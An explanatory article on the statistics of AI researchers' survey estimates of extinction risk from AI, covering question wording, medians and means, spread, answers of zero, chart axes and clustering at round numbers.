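# How AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk from AI are distributed

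## The surveys and the questions they asked

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a survey of researchers who publish at leading artificial intelligence (AI) venues. AI Impacts, a research project based in Berkeley, California, and led by Katja Grace, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Most of the questions are about timing, such as when machines will be able to fold laundry, write a bestselling novel or do every job that people now do. A smaller group is about the consequences of advanced AI, including how likely it is to cause human extinction or a comparably bad outcome.

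The public usually sees AI researchers' estimates as a single number, the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked by size. On the broadest version of the extinction question, the median was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Very different groups can share a median. For example, the median is 5% if a hundred researchers all answer 5%, but also if forty-nine answer zero, two answer 5% and forty-nine answer 90%. The real answers fit neither pattern, but they range from 0% to 100%, which the median doesn't show. In the 2024 round, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported, the average answer to the broadest question was 18.3%, well above the median, and across all versions of the question 26% of the researchers put the chance at 25% or more.

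### Four rounds in eight years

The first two rounds surveyed authors from two conferences, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences rather than in journals, so a list of conference authors is a reasonable stand-in for active researchers. In 2016, 352 authors replied. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the results in 2018, when the paper was already well known. Grace (2025) recalls in *FAQ*, a set of replies to critics of the survey's methodology, that it ranked 16th among the world's most discussed papers of 2017.

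For the second round, six years after the first, AI Impacts invited a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. It sent the invitations between June 12 and August 3, 2022, and 738 people replied. The other half were assigned to a separate survey that used the same address list.

The 2023 round is the largest and the best documented. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They added four venues to the earlier two: the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI topics. The team collected the names of about 21,800 authors who had published at any of the six venues in 2022, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and offered $50 or an equivalent reward for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes. The survey ran from October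 5 to 24, 2023, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, about 15% of those with a working address. Grace, Stewart and colleagues published the results in January 2024 in a preprint with the same title. The peer-reviewed paper, which covers 2022 and 2023 together, followed in October 2025. Anyone can download the anonymized answers and the full list of questions.

Adding venues makes the 2022 and 2023 results harder to compare, since a difference could come from the added participants rather than from researchers changing their minds. Grace and colleagues checked for this by looking at the participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, about 58% of the 2023 sample, and found that their views were very similar to those of the full sample.

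For the fourth round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio, it received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with its own count of 2,778 respondents for 2023. The answers were about 21 months old on publication, so even the newest figures describe what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

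### The four questions

AI Impacts raises the subject in two ways, and the second of them comes in three versions.

In the long-run impact question, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. AI Impacts uses this term to mean that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents then estimate its overall long-run effect on humanity by dividing 100% among five outcomes: extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). People quote the share a respondent places on "extremely bad" as a risk estimate, but extinction is only an example of that outcome, so the respondent could have some other disaster in mind.

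The other three versions, all reprinted in Grace, explicitly mention extinction. In the general question, which has no time limit, respondents estimate how likely it is that further progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The control question has the same outcome but limits the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year question is the general question with "within the next 100 years" added at the end. AI Impacts has used the general and control questions since 2022 and added the 100-year question in 2023.

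The general question logically includes the other two. An extinction within a century is also an extinction at some time, and a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI systems is also one caused by advances in AI. A consistent researcher would therefore never give a narrower question a higher probability than the general one. Yet in both 2022 and 2023 the median answer was 10% on the control question and 5% on the general question, which suggests that wording affects the answers.

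The long-run question also differs a little from the others because respondents have to suppose that high-level machine intelligence arrives. Someone who doubts that it ever will could, without contradiction, give "extremely bad" a 10% chance there and still answer 2% to the general question.

Each respondent saw only one of the three extinction questions, chosen at random. In 2023 about half received the general question and about a quarter received each of the others, giving 1,321, 661 and 655 usable answers. These 2,637 people were 95% of everyone who took part. Almost all of them had also answered the long-run question, which came earlier and which nobody could skip; it received 2,704 answers, or 97%. Only about a quarter of the sample answered the 100-year question because the rest had received a different extinction question. Grace gives these shares to correct the common misreading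 that the rest refused to answer.

Respondents were randomly assigned one of the three versions, so each group is an unbiased sample of all respondents. If two groups differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is the likely cause. No one answered more than one version, so we can compare groups but can't check whether a particular researcher would give a lower number for the next 100 years than for all time. Each person also answered the long-run question, and that answer can be compared with their answer to the version they received.

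The 2022 round had far fewer answers. Of its 738 respondents, 149 answered the general question, 162 the control question, and 559 the long-run question. The median for the general question appears stable from 2022 to 2023, but the 2022 figure is based on only those 149 answers.

The answer format differed too. For the three extinction questions, respondents typed in a number. Grace and colleagues removed stray text such as percent signs and discarded answers below 0 or above 100, of which there were two in 2023. For the long-run question, the form required the five numbers to add up to 100, so there were no invalid answers to discard.

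### What "extinction" covers

News reports tend to mention only extinction. A typical headline is Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. In all three extinction questions, the outcome also includes the permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. A respondent who thinks that people will almost certainly survive, but sees a 20% chance that they permanently lose any say over their own future, should therefore answer at least 20%.

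Gizmodo then describes a 5% chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity. The 5% figure comes from the questions that do not mention control. The question closest to Gizmodo's description does mention control, and its median answer was 10%.

AI Impacts chose the broad wording on purpose. Grace explains that the project cares about any scenario that amounts to the end of humanity, even if some people survive. She also counts it as a weakness of the survey that the answers don't show how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. She suspects that the share is low, because some respondents raised other risks in their written comments and, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. The two halves of the phrase may also call different causes to mind. If so, a respondent who stops reading at "extinction" is answering a different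 question from one who reads to the end.

### Medians, means and spread

To explain the statistics, suppose seven researchers answer the general question with 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

The median is the fourth answer, 5%, with three answers below it and three above. The mean, or ordinary average, is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, which is 98 divided by 7, or 14%. Five of the seven people gave answers below the mean. The two terms are easy to confuse, and IFLScience called the 5% median from the 2023 round the "mean prediction".

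Quartiles mark the quarter points of the ordered answers, just as the median marks the halfway point. In this group the lower quartile is the second answer, 1%, and the upper quartile is the sixth, 20%, though conventions differ slightly for groups this small. The distance between them, 19 percentage points, is the interquartile range, which measures how widely the middle half of the group disagrees.

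The standard deviation measures spread using every answer. It is the square root of the average squared difference between each answer and the mean. Here the squared differences add up to 2,758 and average 394, so the standard deviation is just under 20 percentage points. Statistical software often divides the sum by six instead of seven when the group is a sample from a larger one, which gives about 21.

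If the most worried of the seven people changes their estimate from 60% to 95%, the median stays at 5% and the quartiles stay at 1% and 20%. But the mean rises from 14% to 19%, and the standard deviation rises from about 20 points to about 32.

These answers are skewed to the right, meaning that most are close together at the low end and a few are much higher. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so when the typical answer is 5%, other answers can be much further above it than below it. The mean of answers like these is usually above the median.

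On the long-run question, the mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%.

The table below gives the number of answers, the median and the mean for each question and year. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues, with the medians of the separate questions as Grace lists them, and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio. The 2016 round had only the long-run question. A dash marks a figure that these sources don't give as a number. The body of the journal paper shows the means of the extinction questions for 2022 and 2023 in a chart without printed values. Its axis runs to 25%, while the axis of the matching chart of medians runs only to 10%.

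| Year | Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Long-run impact, "extremely bad" | – | 5% | – |
| 2022 | Long-run impact, "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| 2022 | General | 149 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | Control | 162 | 10% | – |
| 2023 | Long-run impact, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| 2023 | General | 1,321 | 5% | – |
| 2023 | Control | 661 | 10% | – |
| 2023 | 100-year | 655 | 5% | – |
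| 2024 | General | – | 10% | 18.3% |
| 2024 | General, control and 100-year together | 1,489 | – | 18.2% |

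## The spread of answers from 0% to 100%

In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers answered the general question, with estimates ranging from 0% to 100%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarises these answers as a baseline for comparing researchers with AI systems. The median is 5%, the mean is 16.2% and the standard deviation is 23.0 percentage points. The middle 90% of answers range from 0% to 70%.

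### The 2023 answers in order

At least 66 of the 1,321 people (5%) answered 0%, though a typed zero can mean either "impossible" or "very unlikely". The median answer was 5%. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of the group gave at least 10%. If about 40 more people had done so, the median could have been 10%. The 95th percentile was 70%, so the highest 5% of answers were between 70% and 100%.

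The lower half of the researchers gave answers between 0% and 5%. The next 45% gave answers between 5% and 70%, and the highest 5% gave answers between 70% and 100%.

The survey answers do not follow a bell curve, so we cannot assume that about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean. One standard deviation below the mean would be about −7%, which is not a possible answer. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put about 24% of the answers below zero and only about 1% above 70%, where the survey has close to 5%.

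The standard deviation of 23 points is smaller than the roughly 29 points that would result if the answers were evenly distributed between 0% and 100%. It is also well below the maximum for a group with a mean of 16.2%, which is about 37 points. That maximum would require 16.2% of the researchers to answer 100% and all the others 0%. The researchers disagree a great deal, but they are not divided into two camps that are each certain of the outcome.

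The standard deviation of the answers measures how much researchers disagree with each other, not how uncertain each one is. If everyone answered 50%, the standard deviation would be zero, even though each researcher would be as unsure as possible about whether AI will cause extinction. It would be 50 points if half answered 0% and half answered 100%, although every researcher would then be certain.

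The 2023 figures allow us to separate the two. Suppose someone picks one of the 1,321 researchers at random and adopts that person's probability, *p*. Count the outcome as 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, and write *m* for the mean answer. The variance of the outcome (variance is the square of the standard deviation) then has two parts:

*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

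With *m* at 0.162, the left side is 0.136. The variance of *p* is 0.23 squared, or 0.053, which leaves 0.083 for the average of *p*(1 − *p*). So about 39% of the total uncertainty comes from not knowing which researcher to believe, and the other 61% from the researchers' own uncertainty.

The long-run impact question, where respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, shows this personal uncertainty directly. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Of the optimists, the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good outcome. Someone with a high estimate of extinction risk may therefore share many of the hopes of someone with a low one.

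### A panel of 100 invented answers

The summary figures give only a few points in the distribution and don't show how the answers are spread between them. The individual answers are public, and in December 2024 AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code for analysing the survey. Tom Adamczewski wrote the code for a report on the timing forecasts.

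The table below shows the answers of 100 imaginary researchers, because it is easier to explain how the statistics behave with 100 answers than with the survey's 1,321. The answers are invented, but their summary statistics are close to the real ones.

| Answer | People giving it | People at or below it | People at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 16 | 100 |
| 1% | 16 | 32 | 84 |
| 2% | 6 | 38 | 68 |
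| 5% | 15 | 53 | 62 |
| 10% | 14 | 67 | 47 |
| 20% | 11 | 78 | 33 |
| 30% | 7 | 85 | 22 |
| 50% | 8 | 93 | 15 |
| 70% | 4 | 97 | 7 |
| 90% | 3 | 100 | 3 |

The 50th and 51st people in the panel both answer 5%, so the median is 5%. The 100 answers add up to 1,623, so the mean is 16.2%. The next table compares the panel with the survey. In each group, 5% of people answer at or below the 5th percentile, and 95% answer at or below the 95th percentile.

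| Statistic | Invented panel | 2023 survey, general question |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Standard deviation | 22.4 points | 23.0 points |
| Share at or above 10% | 47% | 47% |
| 5th percentile | 0% | 0% |
| 95th percentile | 70% | 70% |
| Highest answer | 90% | 100% |

The panel's standard deviation is slightly too low, partly because nobody in it answers more than 90%.

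The panel's lower quartile is 1% and its upper quartile is 20%, so the interquartile range is 19 percentage points. The table gives only limits on the quartiles of the real answers. The lower quartile is at most 5%, because half the group answered 5% or less, and the upper quartile is at least 10%, because 47% answered 10% or more. The panel's quartiles are well within these limits.

Many other panels would fit about as well. If four of the people who answer 1% changed to 0%, the panel would have 20 zeros instead of 16, but the mean would fall by only 0.04 points and still round to 16.2%, and no other figure in the second table would change. So the panel is not evidence of how many researchers answered zero or any other particular number. It also has only ten different answers, whereas the real respondents could type any number.

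### Linear and logarithmic axes

The same answers can look very different on a chart depending on whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences in percentage points, so 1% is as far from 2% as 50% is from 51%. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1% is as far from 2% as 50% is from 100%.

The next table shows where each answer in the panel falls on two 90-millimetre axes, one linear and one logarithmic. The linear axis starts at 0%. The logarithmic axis starts at 0.1%, and the probability increases tenfold every 30 millimetres.

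| Answer | Position on the linear axis | Position on the logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 mm | 0 mm, by convention |
| 1% | 1 mm | 30 mm |
| 2% | 2 mm | 39 mm |
| 5% | 5 mm | 51 mm |
| 10% | 9 mm | 60 mm |
| 20% | 18 mm | 69 mm |
| 30% | 27 mm | 74 mm |
| 50% | 45 mm | 81 mm |
| 70% | 63 mm | 85 mm |
| 90% | 81 mm | 89 mm |

On the linear axis, 53 of the 100 people fall within the first 5 millimetres, so the chart seems to show a single group that sees almost no risk, followed by a long, thin tail of worried people. On the logarithmic axis, the same 53 people take up more than half the chart, while the 15 people who answer 50% or more fit into the last 9 millimetres. The chart then appears to show a broad hump of opinion between 1% and 50% and a separate pile at the bottom edge.

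That pile is partly a result of how the chart is drawn. Zero has no logarithm, so anyone drawing a logarithmic axis has to choose where to put the zeros. Kauk puts every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom of its logarithmic axis, so a researcher who answered 0.1% looks the same as one who answered 0%. The gap between the zeros and the other answers also depends on where the axis starts. If the 90-millimetre axis started at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the distance from the zeros to the 1% answers would grow from 30 to 45 millimetres.

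Grace and colleagues chart the answers to the long-run impact question on a linear scale. Each vertical bar represents one of 800 randomly chosen respondents and shows how that person divided 100% among the five outcomes. The bars run from the most optimistic respondent to the most pessimistic. The chart makes the range of opinion easy to see, but a 1% chance of an extremely bad outcome takes up only a hundredth of a bar's height, so it is almost impossible to distinguish a respondent who gave 1% from one who gave 0%.

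A linear axis suits questions about the total amount of risk, because an extra percentage point adds the same amount of risk anywhere on the scale. A logarithmic axis is better for comparing judgments about small probabilities. For example, Grace and colleagues cite a study in which Karger and colleagues asked several groups in 2022 how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, and 3% among AI experts. The logarithmic axis makes this roughly eightfold difference easier to see, because the two medians would be 27 millimetres apart on it and only about 2 millimetres apart on the linear axis.

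The logarithmic axis, by contrast, squeezes together answers at the top of the scale. It puts 90% and 99% about a millimetre apart, although the chance of avoiding the catastrophe falls from 10% to 1% between them.

### Has opinion converged?

Opinion converges when people's answers move closer together. The average answer can change, or a survey can estimate it more precisely, without this happening.

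A larger survey gives a more precise average even if people disagree as much as before, so greater precision is easy to mistake for convergence. Precision is usually measured by the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. For the general question in 2023, it is 23 divided by the square root of 1,321, or about 0.6 points. If the 149 answers to this question in 2022 varied as much as those in 2023, the standard error that year was about 1.9 points. The uncertainty band around the average forecast of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is also narrower for 2023 than for 2022. Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample rather than to agreement among respondents.

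The small sample in 2022 also makes the extremes hard to compare. The highest 5% of answers came from about 66 people in 2023 but only seven or eight in 2022, so one or two unusually worried respondents could have changed the upper end of the 2022 results.

The long-run impact question allows a better comparison because it received many more answers in both years, and it offers some evidence of convergence. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% within a year. That drop is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The mean also fell while the median stayed at 5%, which suggests that the higher answers moved closer to the rest. The average probability of an extremely good outcome fell slightly too, so researchers seem to have moved a little away from both extremes.

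The median answer shows no steady trend between 2016 and 2023. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML gave probabilities for the same five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI.

The 2024 results suggest that researchers' estimates were not converging. On the general question, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, about 2 points higher than in 2023. Portfolio doesn't report a standard deviation for 2024, but its combined figures for the three extinction questions set a minimum for the spread. 26% of the researchers answered 25% or more, so the upper quartile was at least 25%, and 49% answered less than 10%, so the lower quartile was below 10%. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of answers, was therefore more than 15 points.

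The mean rose by 2.1 points, about twice the estimated standard error of 1.1 points, so the rise is at the edge of what chance could produce. The standard error estimate assumes that about half of the 1,489 respondents received the general question, as in 2023, and that answers varied as much as they did that year.

Researchers are aware of some of their differences, at least about timing. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

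Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer, much smaller survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This is probably the survey that the news site Cybernews ran online from October 1 to 9, 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the Cybernews results as 39.2% for slowing down and 15.7% for a temporary pause, a total of 54.9%. The 103 participants had all published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. About 44% were from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America.

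In the Cybernews survey, more than four in ten participants saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. This is close to the 41% of respondents who gave at least 10% on the 100-year question in 2023. But a "catastrophe" could be much less severe than extinction or permanent disempowerment. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points in either direction, so the survey could easily miss a moderate change in opinion.

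The other Cybernews answers show no consensus either. Playtech reports that 48.5% of the participants expected AI to have a very good or fairly good effect on humanity in the long run, while 19.4% expected a somewhat negative effect and 9.7% an extremely negative one. When Cybernews asked whether an AI system able to improve itself could become a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not plausible at all.

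The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found a similar range when it surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and experts. It asked about the risk that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others called it low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said too little is known to make an estimate. Researchers who hold this last view can't express it as a percentage, so they can only leave a question like those in ESPAI blank or enter a number they don't really believe.

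## Respondents who answer zero

In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 25% of respondents to the long-run impact question, or about 140 of 559 people, gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 0%. Another 48% answered 10% or more. Only about 27% answered between 0% and 10%, the range that contains the median of 5%.

### Counting the zeros

The 25% figure has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. For later rounds, other statistics limit what share of respondents could have answered zero.

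Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents to the 2023 long-run question gave some probability to both extreme outcomes, so 36% gave zero to at least one. Some of that 36% may have given zero only to the extremely good outcome, so at most 36% gave zero to the extremely bad one. That limit is too loose to show whether zeros became more or less common after 2022.

Kauk reports the 5th percentile of answers to the 2023 general question as 0%, without decimals, so at least the lowest 5% of answers were zero or rounded to zero. The median was 5%, so fewer than half of respondents answered zero. Readers can count the exact share in the open data, where the answers are labelled "extinction_basic_clean".

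For 2024, the figures in Portfolio imply only that at most 49% of the combined answers were zero. For 2016, AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) charts every respondent's answer to the long-run question, ordered by the probability they gave the worst outcome. Measuring the share of zeros from the chart would be unreliable, because AI Impacts warns that its software may have distorted the column widths or left some columns out.

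| Year | Question | Answers | Share answering 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Long-run impact, "extremely bad" | 559 | 25% |
| 2023 | Long-run impact, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | At most 36% |
| 2023 | General | 1,321 | At least about 5%, including answers that round to 0%, and less than half |
| 2024 | General, control and 100-year together | 1,489 | At most 49% |

The 5% in the third row is only a minimum, and the questions for the first and third rows require different kinds of answer, so the two rows don't show a fall from 25% to 5%.

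### Five numbers that must add up to 100

The long-run question makes it easy to answer zero because the five probabilities must add up to 100%, and most people will use round numbers to get there. Someone who believes that the probabilities are 30.2%, 40%, 20%, 9.5% and 0.3% will probably type 30, 40, 20, 10 and 0. On the general question, the same person has only one number to enter, so typing 0.3 takes no extra effort.

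The long-run question also has a milder category than "extremely bad", called "on balance bad", which respondents in 2022 gave an average of 17%. Someone who is worried about AI but has no particular disaster in mind could assign probability to "on balance bad" and none to "extremely bad", so a zero for "extremely bad" doesn't necessarily mean the respondent is optimistic.

The open data can be used to check how much the format matters. If respondents leave a box at zero mainly to simplify the sum, zeros should also be common for the other four outcomes, including "extremely good". Zeros should be concentrated in the "extremely bad" box if respondents enter them because they are convinced that a catastrophe won't happen.

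A researcher who thinks high-level machine intelligence is impossible has a reason to answer zero to the general question, but not to the one that assumes such machines will exist.

### What a zero can mean

Some respondents who answer zero may mean that extinction from AI is impossible. Survey participants also gave absolute answers when Grace and colleagues asked how many years AI would take to reach various milestones, with some typing "never" or "infinity".

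Others may think the outcome is possible but too unlikely to think about. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad put the existential risk from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with a similar view could enter a figure that small in the survey or round it to 0.

Some zeros may also be small positive estimates rounded down. Grace writes that she wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She thinks someone whose estimate is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose either 0 or 1. If she is right, two researchers with the same opinion can be recorded differently, one as seeing no risk and the other as seeing some, and the number of zeros understates how many people think the risk is negligible.

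A zero can also be a much larger estimate that has been rounded down. In the 2022 forecasting tournament run by Karger and colleagues, for example, the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, which rounds to 0% in whole percentages. A respondent who types zero could therefore be certain that AI will never cause extinction, or could think the chance is about 1 in 260.

Finally, a respondent who thinks the question has no sensible answer may enter zero as a protest. This is more likely on the long-run question, which respondents could not skip, than on the extinction questions, which they could leave blank. Few people left them blank, so either few objected to them or those who objected typed a number anyway.

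Other answers from 2022 suggest that most people who answered zero did not dismiss the whole subject. AI Impacts showed respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very capable AI system with slightly wrong goals could do great harm while carrying out its task. Only 4% said the argument did not point to a real problem, and another 14% said the problem was not important. If the people who answered this question were typical of the whole sample, in which 25% answered zero, then at least 21% of the sample answered zero but accepted that the problem was real.

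Answers to the question about AI safety research, meaning work to reduce the risks of AI systems, support the same conclusion. In 2022, 11% of respondents wanted society to give this research less or much less priority. Even if all of them had answered zero on the long-run question, more than half of the zeros would have come from people who wanted safety research to keep its current priority or get more. This doesn't show that these people privately saw some risk of extinction, since there are many other reasons to want safer AI.

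### Telling the meanings apart

Comparing each person's answer to the long-run question with their answer to an extinction question would help show whether a zero reflects a firm view. A respondent who gave zero to "extremely bad" but 1% to extinction has not ruled out catastrophe. Someone who answered zero to both is more likely to hold a firm view, although a person who habitually rounds small probabilities down could give the same answers.

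AI Impacts has used two methods that could each show whether a respondent who enters 0 thinks extinction from AI is impossible, thinks the risk is negligible, or thinks the question is silly. It asks a random subset of respondents to answer some extra questions in their own words, and while developing the survey, it asked test respondents to think aloud as they answered.

A direct follow-up question would be better still. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that measured how convincing experts find various "threat models", or accounts of how AI could cause a disaster, to find out why they disagree. It defines scepticism about AI risk to include both doubt about these accounts and the belief that the risks are unfounded. A zero means something different under each attitude, because someone who only doubts an account may still give it a small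 probability.

ESPAI could include a follow-up question for everyone who types 0, with the options less than 1 in 200, less than 1 in 10,000, less than 1 in a million, and no chance at all. These options might influence the answers, however, because people in experiments have given much lower estimates when answering in odds than in percentages.

### The argument against a literal zero

As a statement of probability, an exact zero is hard to defend because no evidence could ever change it. The standard rule for revising a probability, Bayes' rule, is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

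new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose one researcher thinks the chance that AI will cause extinction is one in a million, and another thinks it is exactly zero. Both then see evidence that would be 1,000 times as likely if AI were going to cause extinction as if it weren't. The first researcher's estimate rises to about 0.1%, and a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about 50%. The second researcher's estimate is still zero, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. Statisticians use the name Cromwell's rule for the advice not to assign a probability of 0% or 100% to anything that isn't true or false by logic alone, so the rule applies equally to the respondents who answered 100%.

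Few researchers would say that nothing could change their minds about the future of AI. The 2022 survey made it possible to check whether people who had answered zero later changed their answers. AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, and repeated questions they had answered before. If someone gave "extremely bad" a zero in the earlier survey and 5% in 2022, their zero did not mean that no evidence could change their mind.

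The usual reply is that respondents round to whole percentages, as people do in ordinary speech. A weather forecast of a 0% chance of rain doesn't mean that rain is impossible. On this reading, a zero means "less than half a percent", and the argument against literal zeros doesn't apply because hardly anyone gave one. Grace's remark about tiny fractions of a percent supports this reading, though she was guessing what respondents meant and didn't measure it.

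The reply works well for the survey's main statistics. Grace notes that the true size of these small answers doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean. If every zero on the 2022 long-run question stood for 0.4%, the mean would rise from 14% to 14.1%.

The zeros are less useful for deciding what to do, because an answer of 0% in the survey could stand for a 0.4% chance of literal extinction or a chance of one in a billion. In a world of 8 billion people, the first amounts to 32 million expected deaths and the second to eight.

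### Zeros on a logarithmic axis

The same ambiguity causes trouble on a logarithmic axis, where the steps from 1% to 0.1% to 0.01% can continue forever without reaching zero.

Among the 88 superforecasters in the Karger tournament, the highest estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest estimate above zero, and some people answered exactly zero. A logarithmic chart has no place for zero, so an analyst who wants to include those answers has to invent a value for them, such as one in a quadrillion. If each tenfold change takes 30 millimetres, an axis from 100% down to that value is 450 millimetres long, compared with 90 millimetres for an axis that stops at 0.1%. Much of the extra length would reflect the analyst's choice of value rather than anyone's estimate.

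The value invented to replace zeros also affects measures of spread. The table below uses the panel of 100 invented answers from the previous section, 16 of which are zeros. It gives the standard deviation of the logarithms, converted back into a multiple. A multiple of 4 means an answer one standard deviation from the centre is either four times the centre or a quarter of it.

| Treatment of the 16 zeros | One standard deviation, as a multiple |
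|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4 |
| Count them as 0.1% | 8 |
| Count them as 0.01% | 16 |
| Count them as one in a quadrillion | About 140,000 |

Leaving out the zeros removes the people at one extreme, so the group looks more united than it is. If each zero is counted as one in a quadrillion, those 16 answers account for nearly all of the disagreement. A single zero can also pull an average of odds down to zero.

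Answers of zero also caused a problem elsewhere in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The survey asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their area of AI had come since they started working in it, and the team used the answers to estimate how long the rest would take. That calculation divides by the fraction, and three people had answered 0, so the team replaced those answers with 0.00000000098989, which implies an implausibly long wait. But they reported the median projection, 19 years, which would be the same if the replacement were ten times smaller.

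Statistics that depend only on the order of the answers are safer for this reason. The invented panel's quartiles, 1% and 20%, differ by a factor of 20 whether the zeros count as 0.1% or as one in a quadrillion. But even these statistics become unreliable when there are enough zeros. In 2022, 25% of the answers to the long-run question were zero, so the lower quartile falls at the boundary between the zeros and the smallest positive answers. On a chart, the zeros need no invented value if they appear as a separate bar, labelled with their share, beside a logarithmic axis for the other answers.

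## Clustering at round numbers

A researcher who thinks the risk is around 6% will probably answer 5%, and one who thinks it is around 12% will probably answer 10%. When many people round like this, answers pile up at a few values with very few in between, which statisticians call heaping. In the ESPAI data, the piles are likely at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The piles at 5% and 10% matter most because the middle of the distribution is close to the gap between them.

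### Evidence of heaping in the published figures

The published summaries show the minimum number of researchers who answered 5%. Counting the responses in the open data would show exactly how many gave each round-number answer.

On the 2023 long-run impact question, Grace and colleagues found that 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so 42% gave it less. The median was 5%, so everyone between the 42nd and 50th percentiles must have answered exactly 5%. That is 8% of the 2,704 respondents, or about 216 people. The number who answered 5% is probably larger, because another 12% of respondents, just above the median, gave at least 5% but less than 10%.

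Together these groups make up 20% of respondents. If their estimates were spread evenly over 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 9%, 4% of respondents would have chosen each value. At least twice that share chose 5%.

Answers to the three extinction questions also cluster, but less sharply. Grace noted that the 45th percentile of the combined answers in 2023 was 5%, the same as the median, so at least 5% of the 2,637 respondents, or about 130, answered exactly 5%.

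Evidence for the other clusters is indirect. Across the four rounds, all nine published medians for the long-run and extinction questions are either 5% or 10%. That would be surprising if researchers freely used numbers like 6%, 7%, 8% or 9%.

Other questions in the survey have round medians too. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that technological progress would be much faster 2 years and 30 years after high-level machine intelligence arrives, and the medians were 20% and 80%. They also asked how likely it was that there would be AI vastly better than humans at all professions at those same two points, and the medians were 10% and 60%. Three of these four medians were the same in 2016, and the fourth rose from 50% to 60%.

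Medians are not always round numbers. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median probability was 27% for an "on balance good" outcome and 16% for a neutral one. The fact that all nine medians are 5% or 10% therefore suggests that estimates cluster at round numbers, but it doesn't show how strongly they do.

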